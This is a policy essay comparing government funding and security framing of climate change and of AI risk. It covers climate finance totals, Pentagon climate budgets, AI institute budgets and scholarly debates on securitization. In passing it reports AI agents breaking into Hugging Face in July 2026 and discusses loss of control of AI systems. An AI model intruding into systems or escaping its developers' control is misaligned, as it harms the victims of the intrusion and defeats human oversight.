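Far more money goes into climate change than into the safety of AI, but the best-known climate figure measures something quite different from a government programme. According to Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025, on a preliminary estimate. They work for the Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory organization. (Sums in this section are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.)

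The total includes public and private money, spent at home and abroad, on anything that cuts emissions or helps people adapt. It covers the full cost of investments such as wind farms and railways, and excludes resale of existing assets, insurance and loan guarantees. In 2024 it broke down as follows:

- $1.9 trillion went to mitigation and only $64 billion to adaptation, with $36 billion serving both;
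- energy, transport and buildings took nearly 95 percent of the mitigation money;
- households spent $332 billion, on things such as electric cars, heat pumps and efficient appliances;
- governments directly provided $140 billion, about 7 percent of the total, although public banks and state-owned companies added a good deal more.

Much of this spending would have happened in some form without concern about the climate. When a family replaces a broken-down car with an electric one, the purchase counts as climate finance, even though the extra cost of choosing electric may be small or even negative. The same applies when a country that needs a new power station builds a low-carbon one. The $2 trillion is therefore a fair measure of how much low-carbon equipment the world is buying, but not of what people are giving up to limit warming.

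India has also questioned the figure. Its *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* asks for closer scrutiny of the scope, methods and data before a UN finance committee relies on them. In 2021 India's ambassador told the Security Council that rich countries had failed to pay for climate action, so India has reason to be wary of a record total that is mostly domestic investment (about 85 percent in 2024).

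Growth in climate finance has slowed from 30 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in 2024 and about 2.5 percent in 2025. Abraham and colleagues estimate that at least $6.2 trillion a year will be needed by 2035, three times the present level. Cross-border public funding, on which the poorest countries depend, fell by 6 percent in 2024, and the amount going to the least developed countries fell by 24 percent. The aid budgets that supply much of this money shrank further in 2025. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that official development assistance dropped by 23.3 percent that year, the largest fall on record, and that the United States accounted for 70 percent of the drop. Many donors have tried to shield climate projects from these cuts.

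### The Pentagon's climate budget before and after 2025

American defence spending is a better test of how the security label affects budgets, because the Pentagon published a list of what it counted as climate spending. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $617 million | climate items identified in the budget |
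| 2023 | $3.1 billion | request, with a wider list of items |
| 2024 | $5.1 billion | request |
| 2026 | $1.6 billion | cut to "climate spending" |
| 2027 | more than $1.6 billion | earlier cuts to "woke" programmes, kept in place |

Conger (2022) warned in *Unpacking the Pentagon's $3.1 Billion Climate Request* that the contents of the categories had changed, making it hard to compare 2022 with 2023, so the figure's apparent eightfold growth in two years may be misleading. He found one $476 million item an "awkward fit". It covered payments to private companies that install energy-saving equipment on bases and take their fee out of the savings. By 2024 such contracts had grown to $654.5 million, about an eighth of the total. The Department of Defense's *Enhancing Combat Capability* (2023) states that without these projects the military's utility bills would have been at least that much higher,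 so the payments largely replaced other spending.

The 2024 list also contains a $127 million water treatment plant for the Marine Corps and two child care centres, included because they were pilot projects for energy-saving buildings. More than $1.3 billion was for research, some of it on hybrid vehicles and on aircraft with a new wing shape that could fly further with heavier loads. These may all be good purchases, but some would surely have gone ahead under another heading. The Pentagon's lists could also leave out spending that belonged on them. Conger noted that the 2023 list covered very little of the military construction budget, although every new building built to modern standards makes a base more resilient.

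The officers who called climate change a threat multiplier in 2007 were worried about failing states and conflict abroad. The part of the 2024 defence budget request closest to that worry covered war games, exercises, disaster relief and work with allies. It came to $54.6 million, about 1 percent of the climate spending listed in the request. Although Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin had called the climate crisis one of the few threats that deserved the word "existential", all the listed climate spending came to only about 0.6 percent of ordinary defence spending that year.

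The Department of Defense had also begun to change its language while Austin was still in charge. Its budget book for 2023 was *Meeting the Climate Challenge* (2022). A year later, officials put combat capability first in the title and climate risk second, and requested $2 billion more. They evidently thought Congress would pay more readily for combat than for climate.

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth told the military services to find roughly $50 billion, about 8 percent of the budget, for President Trump's priorities. He named climate and diversity programmes among the targets. According to Fortune (2025), it was unclear how these could add up to such a sum. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists nearly $30 billion that officials moved to other purposes in the 2026 request, of which only $1.6 billion came from climate spending and $40.5 million from diversity programmes.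 Most of the rest came from the civilian workforce, consultants and weapons projects. The House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Savings and Reforms* counts the same $1.6 billion among the savings in its defence bill.

Outsiders cannot say exactly what the department stopped buying. The Miami Herald identified a $6 million grant to reduce emissions from Navy ships but could not establish where most of the remaining cuts would fall. Subtracting $1.6 billion from $5.1 billion does not give the amount left, because the $1.6 billion is a change to plans for 2026 and the $5.1 billion is a request for 2024. *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the 2027 budget, promises to keep "more than $1.6 billion" in cuts to diversity and other "woke" programmes and does not mention climate. But diversity programmes made up so little of the earlier savings that this is almost certainly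 the climate cut under a new name.

In fiscal year 2025, the department received $5.2 billion in extra funding for natural disasters, more than three times what it later saved on climate spending.

### What the AI institutes receive

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI, according to the official explanation of the law quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

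The three institutes' published figures do not measure the same thing.

| Body | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | testing and standards, but also promoting American AI |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | more than £15 million | research grants only, not staff or in-house research |
| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | A$29.8 million over four years | the institute as a whole |

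Even the American figure is not purely a safety budget. NIST (2026) lists CAISI's areas of work as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure, but does not list loss of control. The proposed increase for 2027 is large, but the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) justifies the increase by the need for "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Supporters of AI testing have adopted the same argument. A letter to House appropriators published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) calls for full funding of NIST's AI work, including safety-related research and testing, because it helps maintain "the United States' edge".

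Britain's AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, which excludes the model testing it is best known for. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the technology department.

All three governments plan to spend far more on building and using AI. Australia lists A$1 billion for investment in critical technologies, including AI. Britain has backed a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* announces £1.6 billion for AI from the national research funder over four years. In the US, the Department of War's (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) asks for $58.5 billion for AI and command systems, about two thousand times what the administration wants for CAISI.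 Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion would go to a "sovereign AI Arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure, over several years, if Congress passes a separate bill to pay for it.

Computing centres cost more than testers, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority. But it does show that a security label can attract enormous sums to AI without much of the money going towards making AI safe. A defence ministry that sees AI as a security matter may reasonably conclude that it needs more AI. Climate change is different because hardly anyone thinks more warming would help the armed forces.

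### Do governments take climate seriously and ignore AI?

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) argues that humanity faces two "civilisation-scale risks" but takes only one, climate change, seriously. For climate change he lists the IPCC, the Paris agreement, net zero commitments, compulsory company reporting and "hundreds of billions of dollars" for mitigation. For AI he finds a few underfunded institutes, voluntary promises, and a research community that would fit into one conference hall. Chatonsky invests in AI companies and advises them, so he is not a natural opponent of the industry.

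AI has no equivalent of the UN climate convention or Britain's Climate Change Act, so he is right about the law. He is also right about the institutes, if the test is whether their budgets match the danger he describes.

His argument about money is weaker. Investors put most of those billions into power stations and vehicles that they expect to pay for themselves. AI safety has no comparable product. A country can replace a coal plant with solar panels and still have electricity, but nobody offers a safe substitute that can do the same work as a dangerous superintelligence. People worried about AI often ask companies to train models more slowly, delay releases or leave out some abilities. The cost is income those companies never earn, which doesn't appear in any public budget, so a government could take loss of control very seriously and still spend little on it.

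Comparing spending on similar tasks is fairer. Australia's national climate risk assessment cost only about one and a half times as much per year as the country now gives its AI institute, and the institute's funding is meant to continue.

Chatonsky also somewhat overstates how little exists to govern AI. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks. He proposes a UN panel of scientists, and the General Assembly created a similar one in 2025, though it is younger and weaker than the IPCC. Two weeks before he published, the American government forced two frontier models off the market, but it acted because of hacking, so this does not refute his point about loss of control.

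His picture of climate policy needs a similar correction, although he accepts that present efforts are not enough. Current policies would still overshoot the Paris goal by a wide margin, and aid is falling. Governments have built far more institutions for climate change than for AI, but they started some thirty years earlier. Chatonsky attributes the gap to thermometers, satellites and ice cores, which make climate change easy to see and measure. That is plausible, and it suggests that measurement leads governments to build institutions at least as much as alarming words do.

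### Why a rise after a label proves little

To know what a label did to a budget, we would need to know what the budget would have been without it:

effect of the label = actual budget − budget without the label

Nobody can observe what a labelled programme's budget would have been without the label, but researchers can estimate it by looking at a similar unlabelled programme. Suppose two programmes each receive $100 million. A minister calls the subject of one an existential threat, and its budget rises to $160 million, while the other's rises to $140 million. If the programmes differed in no other way, the label accounts for $20 million of the $60 million increase. They usually do differ, because ministers tend to label causes they already mean to fund.

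Elections are the most obvious rival explanation. The White House's *President Biden's FY 2023 Budget Reduces Energy Costs, Combats the Climate Crisis* (2022) reports a request for $44.9 billion for the "climate crisis", nearly 60 percent more than in fiscal year 2021. Biden had campaigned on climate change and would probably have asked for more money whatever he called it. Both the label and the request came with his presidency, and another president removed both in 2025. The Pentagon's figures follow the same pattern, so they cannot distinguish the effect of the word "existential" from that of who was in office.

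A label also changes what officials count as spending on a problem. When a president makes climate a priority, every department has a reason to find climate benefits in its existing work. If the next president calls climate spending wasteful, departments have a reason to describe the same work in other terms. Recorded spending can therefore rise and fall much more than the actual work does.

The cost of equipment probably affects global climate finance more than any label does. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity from solar panels fell by around 90 percent and the cost of battery storage by 93 percent, according to Abraham and colleagues. Cheap equipment attracts buyers who have no interest in the climate. Falling prices also make dollar totals misleading, because spending can fall even when people buy the same number of panels. This may explain some of the slower growth in climate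 finance since 2021.

Companies also push for government support once a technology makes money. Carmakers and solar firms want subsidies, and AI companies want public computing centres and favourable rules. Governments that import oil and gas have another reason to buy wind turbines, because they want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Disasters also lead to public spending. Tyndall Air Force Base received money after a hurricane in 2018, under a president who had stopped labelling climate change a security threat.

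The extinction warning does not fully explain government spending on AI. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the task force that became its AI institute. ChatGPT had been out for five months, and ministers wanted Britain to build AI as well as make it safe. The Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement until a month after the announcement, so the statement cannot have prompted that funding, though it may have helped to turn the task force into a permanent institute. In the United States, the administration asked to more than double CAISI's funding in the same year that the president called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

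China is the strongest reason to doubt that climate finance depends on a security label. In 2021 its delegate warned the Security Council against the "securitization" of climate change, yet in 2024 China accounted for $737 billion of climate finance, more than a third of the world total and close to the $822 billion for all advanced economies combined. When Chinese investment in solar and wind power fell in 2025, Abraham and colleagues linked the drop to uncertainty over new pricing rules for renewable electricity.

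## Arguments for and against treating climate change and AI as security threats

The dispute over whether to call climate change and AI security threats is partly separate from the dispute over how dangerous they are. Someone who believes that warming will kill millions of people may still not want generals to run climate policy, and someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control may still want intelligence agencies to test whether it helps hackers. The dispute over the labels concerns what governments do after adopting them, and nearly twenty years of cases now provide evidence on that.

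### Urgency and the officials it reaches

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". He was referring both to superintelligent systems and to AI that could help with biological weapons. According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he said that governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate change, that people were living with the consequences, and that there was no room for the same delay with AI. Many supporters of strong labels similarly reason that early and alarming warnings from experts should lead governments to act sooner.

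Climate policy supports only half of this argument. Delay certainly did harm, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime is still in the air. But governments heard and used strong language. Retired American officers called warming a threat multiplier in 2007, the Security Council first debated it that same month, and British MPs declared a climate emergency in 2019. Progress was slow mainly because cutting emissions was expensive and countries disagreed about who should pay. AI now gets plenty of attention too. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) says AI has raced to the front of the global conversation, yet three years after Hassabis's interview there is still no worldwide treaty on it.

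Hassabis also wanted governments to learn from existing international bodies, which is probably the more useful part of his comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (Wiener and Rowell, 2025) also looks to climate policy for lessons. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends as a model the successful 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists agreed on the danger, manufacturers had alternatives, and poorer countries received money and technology to help them switch. Frontier AI does not yet meet any of these conditions, and calling it a security threat would not change that. AI also develops faster, and the companies and countries involved would immediately lose more by holding back.

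The labels have a clearer advantage in bringing in powerful officials. Security agencies have money, legal powers and staff who can handle secrets. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that getting one state to act is usually easier than starting with an international agreement. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded their research. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an existing export rule to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and no climate measure in Australia, Britain or the United States has moved nearly as fast.

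Defence and security ministries may have little control over the causes of climate change. Most emissions come from power stations, vehicles, factories and farms, which other departments oversee. A defence minister can raise the floors of an air base above the expected flood level but cannot close a coal mine. Security institutions are better suited to dealing with AI, because intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories know how to test whether a model would help a hacker or a bomb-maker. They have less relevant experience of software that resists its developers.

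Supporters also argue that security planners know how to act on incomplete evidence. This is a strength when proof would come only with the disaster itself. But in 2003 Britain joined the invasion of Iraq because of intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Precaution is easiest to defend when the step does little harm and can be reversed. If officials delay an AI model's release by 30 days and the danger turns out not to exist, the company loses some income. A security label can justify that kind of delay, but it can also justify a war, which is much harder to put right if it was a mistake.

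### Military answers, secrecy and public debate

Critics fear that security bodies will see every problem as theirs to handle. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer some evidence for this. They coded the language of 25 texts on AI by American officials, technical experts and news organizations. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, 20.3 percent of the codes they assigned concerned regulation and 1.6 percent militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president, 3.3 percent concerned regulation and 10.7 percent militarization, and the commission mentioned China 696 times.

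Two documents are too few to establish a rule, and a commission on national security would be expected to write about armies. The paper also notes that most of the texts about threats date from President Trump's first term and most of those about risk management from President Biden's. It calls this pattern inconclusive, but the party in power may explain the difference just as well as the type of institution does.

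The armed forces themselves have been reluctant to take the lead on climate change. Australia's defence department told a Senate committee in 2018 that its forces had not been set up for disaster relief, and the 2023 defence review recommended using troops only as a last resort in domestic emergencies. The military focus did less obvious harm, in that the committee asked for posts and plans that Defence could supply but set no target for the country's emissions. The fear of militarization is better founded for AI, as the Pentagon's planned AI "arsenal" shows.

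Governments that treat climate change and AI as security threats have kept some of their assessments secret. Australia classified its assessment of foreign climate risks, Britain released its ecosystem assessment only after a freedom of information request, and the United States classified its test for dangerous hacking ability in AI models. Secrecy is easier to defend for tests of whether a model can help with weapons than for forecasts of failing harvests, because people need those forecasts to prepare.

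A more fundamental objection is that talk of survival takes decisions away from the public. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute base this objection on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much danger to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over this decision by invoking a race with China and speculative existential risks. They add that these groups use engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, so loosely that the terms guarantee little.

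In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low, but no legislature had said how low it needed to be. Companies have been able to make such judgements largely because lawmakers left the matter open, and some of their executives have since asked governments for common tests. It has become harder to argue that existential risk from loss of control is merely speculative since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although that attack came nowhere near causing extinction.

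Hobson and Corry worry that almost any measure can seem proportionate if all of humanity is at stake, and that an existing security elite would probably choose the measures. They cite a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilization. Governments have so far used the labels much more modestly. The British climate emergency declaration brought no emergency powers, and Senator Sanders's declaration on AI had no legal effect. He also used his speech to try to start a public debate on AI in Congress, where there had been very little.

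### How a threat to humanity becomes a contest between states

Nathan Sears, the political scientist who traced the failure of macrosecuritization mainly to rivalry between great powers, began from the lack of any world authority that can speak and act for humanity. The great powers decide instead, and two accounts of the danger compete for their leaders' attention. In one, humanity needs protection from a technology. In the other, the nation needs protection from a rival. Agreement is possible if the first account prevails. If the second does, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. The summary of his dissertation in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* lists three conditions that affect which account wins:

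- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much influence the advocates of each account have at home, and what their interests are;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

Sears tested this on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972) and AI since 2014. In another paper, he counted only China, Russia and the United States as great powers because he judged that only their national capabilities could threaten humanity's existence.

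Sears's account fits the AI cases of 2026 closely, although he died in March 2023, two months before the Center for AI Safety's statement. American and Chinese officials both describe AI as a contest for power, companies and defence ministries have invested heavily in AI, and the American president calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Climate change, which was not one of the dissertation's three cases, fits less well. In 2021 India objected mainly to who would decide and who would pay. The United States reversed its position when the presidency changed hands, although its rivalry with China continued. The last two of Sears's conditions, domestic influence and leaders' beliefs, explain that reversal better than the balance of power does.

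Uchaev and Kvartalnov suggest a different obstacle. They studied the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, and found that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats to everyone, meaning that they come to treat these threats as permanent. If so, great powers might neglect a danger to humanity even when they are on good terms.

Rivalry can also make a shared danger worse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that this belief rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently weaken its safeguards for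 a lead of a few months. Abiri accepts that AI endangers national security and wants stronger rules for that reason. The article therefore opposes using the security label to justify deregulation, but does not oppose the label itself.

A supporter of racing could reply that a narrow lead is a reason to go faster. The strength of this reply depends on whether a brief lead could become permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace and give one state a decisive advantage. A lead of a few months might then decide the race. But the winner would also have very little time to check whether it could control its AI systems, so racing would be most dangerous under the same conditions that make winning most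 valuable.

Rendall and his co-authors describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States might lose, the second is war, and the third is losing control of AI. War could come about because governments in a hurry might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Both sides might also believe they would win, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles. Some scholars think countermeasures would still protect submarines and mobile missiles from a surprise attack, but a government that feared such an attack might fire first in a crisis. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could help to create one.

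However, national security measures sometimes protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that makes AI developers limit what their models can do in biology. The state may care only about its own citizens, but an engineered disease would cross borders, so the limits make other countries safer too. Even a measure against a rival can help. If the United States made its companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Problems arise when the state mainly wants to win, because it might then cut safety tests or, at worst, bomb another country's data centres.

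Their historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated during the Cold War after giving up their own programmes for national reasons. This shows that rival great powers can reach agreement. But the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge programme after it signed, and the treaty had no inspectors to discover this. An AI treaty without a means of verification could fail in the same way.

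Governments would also need to agree on what they were making safe. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* analyses which words appear near "safety" in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" is most closely associated with "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States, and "stability" in China, where one word means both safety and security. A treaty promising "safe AI" might therefore commit one government to protecting consumers, another to preventing technical faults, and a third to controlling what chatbots say about politics. The Inquirer opinion article *AI's greatest risk* suggests that countries now compete over how to define AI risk.

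### Nuclear weapons, climate engineering and AI

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall (2026) builds on Sears's work to ask how a technology that could destroy humanity gets adopted and then becomes almost impossible to give up. The main case is the atomic bomb. People at first disagreed about whether it threatened human survival. Leading scientists called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and foreign policies depended on the weapons.

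The second part of the explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make a serious problem rarer at the price of making it far worse when it comes. Deterrence may well prevent major wars in most years, but it will be catastrophic if it ever fails. People alive today get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on later generations. A small calculation shows how this looks to a politician. If p is the chance of disaster in any one year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is:

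1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, as an illustration, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year is 0.5 percent, the chance is about 2 percent over a four-year term and 39 percent over a century. Each government can reasonably expect to leave office before a catastrophe happens, so each can leave the problem to its successor.

Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could follow the same pattern. It would reduce the heat in most years and so tempt governments to keep burning fossil fuels. If the spraying stopped, the planet would warm suddenly, and the added emissions would make that warming worse.

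Rendall is less certain about AI. Some researchers expect the danger to pass once they work out how to make a superintelligence pursue human aims. But if this needs constant work, as public health does, some risk will remain every year, and companies and governments will always be tempted to build a more powerful system. Unlike bombs, AI is also useful to ordinary businesses and households, so giving it up later could be even harder.

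This history both supports and weakens the case for labeling a technology a security threat early. As Hassabis argued, the best time to limit a technology is before people depend on it. But prominent scientists warned early about the atomic bomb, and their warnings weren't enough because the men who had to agree on limits either doubted the danger or feared each other more than the bomb.

### Whether ordinary risk management is enough

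Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to stop describing AI as a threat, manage it as a risk instead, and eventually deal with it through ordinary politics. They adapt a scheme that separates these three approaches. The examples in the last two rows of the table are not theirs.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | defend against a direct danger to survival | reduce the conditions that could lead to harm | balance the issue against other goods |
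| Typical measures | exceptional, sometimes secret | precautions and safety margins | compromise |
| Climate example | no clear case | Australia's national risk assessment | Britain's net zero law |
| AI example | the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Britain's AI Security Institute | payment for writers whose work trains AI |

Governments can do much of what people want from AI policy without presenting AI as a threat to survival. Biden's order required developers of large models to report their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that similar duties are normal in aviation and the drug industry. They admit that risk management has its own drawbacks. It can spread a vague, permanent unease and make insecurity seem a normal part of life. It also requires governments to trust each other and to update their rules quickly, which they have rarely managed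 with AI.

The paper argues that ordinary politics has a limit, and that governments would probably need to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. This seems doubtful, because how strict a rule is doesn't depend on how a government makes it. The Montreal Protocol ended the production of whole classes of chemicals through a treaty and national laws. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, went to a Senate committee like any other bill.

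Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied every crash and regulators changed the rules. Irreversible harm is harder to manage this way because, as Bostrom and Spratt both argued, nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Near misses can provide some of the missing experience, as the July break-in did. But the AI Security Institute's directors have warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI might appear only once it was under way.

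The other substitute for experience is a risk limit set in advance. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per year for any one person, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk from it equals the chance that it happens, and we can compare forecasts of it with this limit. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast for the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 per year for the superforecasters, half of Starr's limit, and 1 in 2,600 for the experts, about four times the limit.

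The comparison is rough. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably reject it, since they object to replacing established safety engineering with speculative forecasts. A limit meant for individuals is also too lenient for an event that kills everyone at once, because it gives no extra weight to the end of humanity. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary risk management can deal with extinction. A regulator who applied Starr's limit to the experts' figure would refuse to approve the technology, without declaring an emergency.

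Climate change is easier to manage with limits set in advance because much of the irreversible harm builds up gradually. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate how much more will cause a given amount of warming, so a parliament can set an emissions limit decades ahead, as Britain's did. Such limits work less well for sudden changes, such as the loss of the low clouds that shade the ocean, because nobody knows the threshold precisely.

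For both problems, someone must have the power to enforce the limit, which Britain's and Australia's AI institutes do not have.

### Whether the existential label serves AI companies

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites this as a sign that the idea was shaping policy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* is more critical. It points out that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, and that seconds after her warning von der Leyen praised the "voluntary rules" that AI companies had designed in the United States.

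She used a very strong label but proposed a very weak remedy, much as the Australian senators did in 2018. That suited the companies, but it isn't evidence that they arranged it. AlgorithmWatch attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit published it, and leading academic scientists also signed it. The European Union later adopted its AI Act in 2024, which imposes binding duties on the same companies. The Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so the extinction warning neither created nor prevented it.

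Bareis and his co-authors reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Authors often compared AI to a human rival or assumed that it would become conscious, and few discussed the power of large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of the academic literature up to September 2024, when the search was run, but the review leaves out company reports and independent model tests, which contain much of the technical evidence. Bareis and his co-authors also write that Elon Musk and other technology figures close to the Trump administration helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, though Trump's posts in September 2026 suggest otherwise.

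*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three accounts of AI whose proponents compete to influence budgets and laws. People who warn of extinction want technical safety research and global containment. "Accelerationists" hold that regulation threatens innovation and geopolitical advantage. Critics of present harms focus on surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias. The accelerationist account serves AI companies most directly, because accelerationists argue for fewer rules. In 2025, as Abiri reports, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its chief executive had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. The industry has therefore presented AI both as an extinction risk and as a matter of national rivalry, and the second label has benefited it more clearly.

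The extinction warning has sometimes hurt the companies' interests. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made large developers legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* (Sinclair, 2026) quotes a BBC report that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2026 that a "kill switch" that outsiders could check might have to be mandatory. Such rules could still leave a few companies in control of AI, as Yann LeCun complained, but the warnings also cost the industry money when share prices fell.

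Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable judges of its risks, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. The warning about bias is sensible, but it applies equally to reassurance from people like Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips. It applies less to people who resign, such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over safety concerns. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that his departure began the wave of alarm in September 2026. The six researchers think predictions of an imminent AI apocalypse are spurious, but they regard reckless expansion in the race to AGI as a bigger threat. One can therefore reject the extinction warning and still want to restrain AI companies.

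### Whether national interest decides which risks governments stress

On 4 December 2026, Watts Up With That?, a website opposed to mainstream climate science, published *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change*. Its central claim is that governments depart from the scientific assessments as their national interests require, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". The site credits the article only to a "Guest Blogger", so readers cannot check the author's expertise or interests. The claim is still worth testing because governments have interests in both fields.

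Governments' positions on these risks match their economic interests only in some cases. If interests determined the positions, countries that import oil and gas would exaggerate the danger of warming, exporters would minimize it, and countries with leading AI companies would minimize the danger of AI. Russia, a large exporter, did veto the Security Council's draft resolution on climate, and the president of the United States, which leads in AI, dismisses fears about it. But the US government stopped labeling climate change a security threat in 2025, although American interests in oil, gas and AI had hardly changed since 2024. China imports a great deal of oil and sells much of the world's clean energy equipment, yet it opposed treating climate change as a security matter. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but its prime minister warns about AI more loudly than almost any other leader.

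The claim also needs a standard for what counts as exaggeration, and climate change has one. The IPCC has not described warming as an existential threat to humanity, so officials who do are going beyond it. The detailed assessments that governments commissioned made more limited claims. American intelligence analysts excluded both denial and near-term extinction from their 2021 estimate, and Australia's 2025 ratings go no higher than severe harm. For AI, no scientific body has comparable standing, and expert forecasts differ by a factor of eight. A government can ignore a known incident, as Trump did with the July break-in, but nobody can say how much it understates the risk from AI because that risk hasn't been measured.

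Chatonsky, who does not doubt climate science, also sees a large response to climate change and a small one to AI. He says that even the climate response is not enough, so his comparison is a reason to do more about AI but not to do less about climate change.
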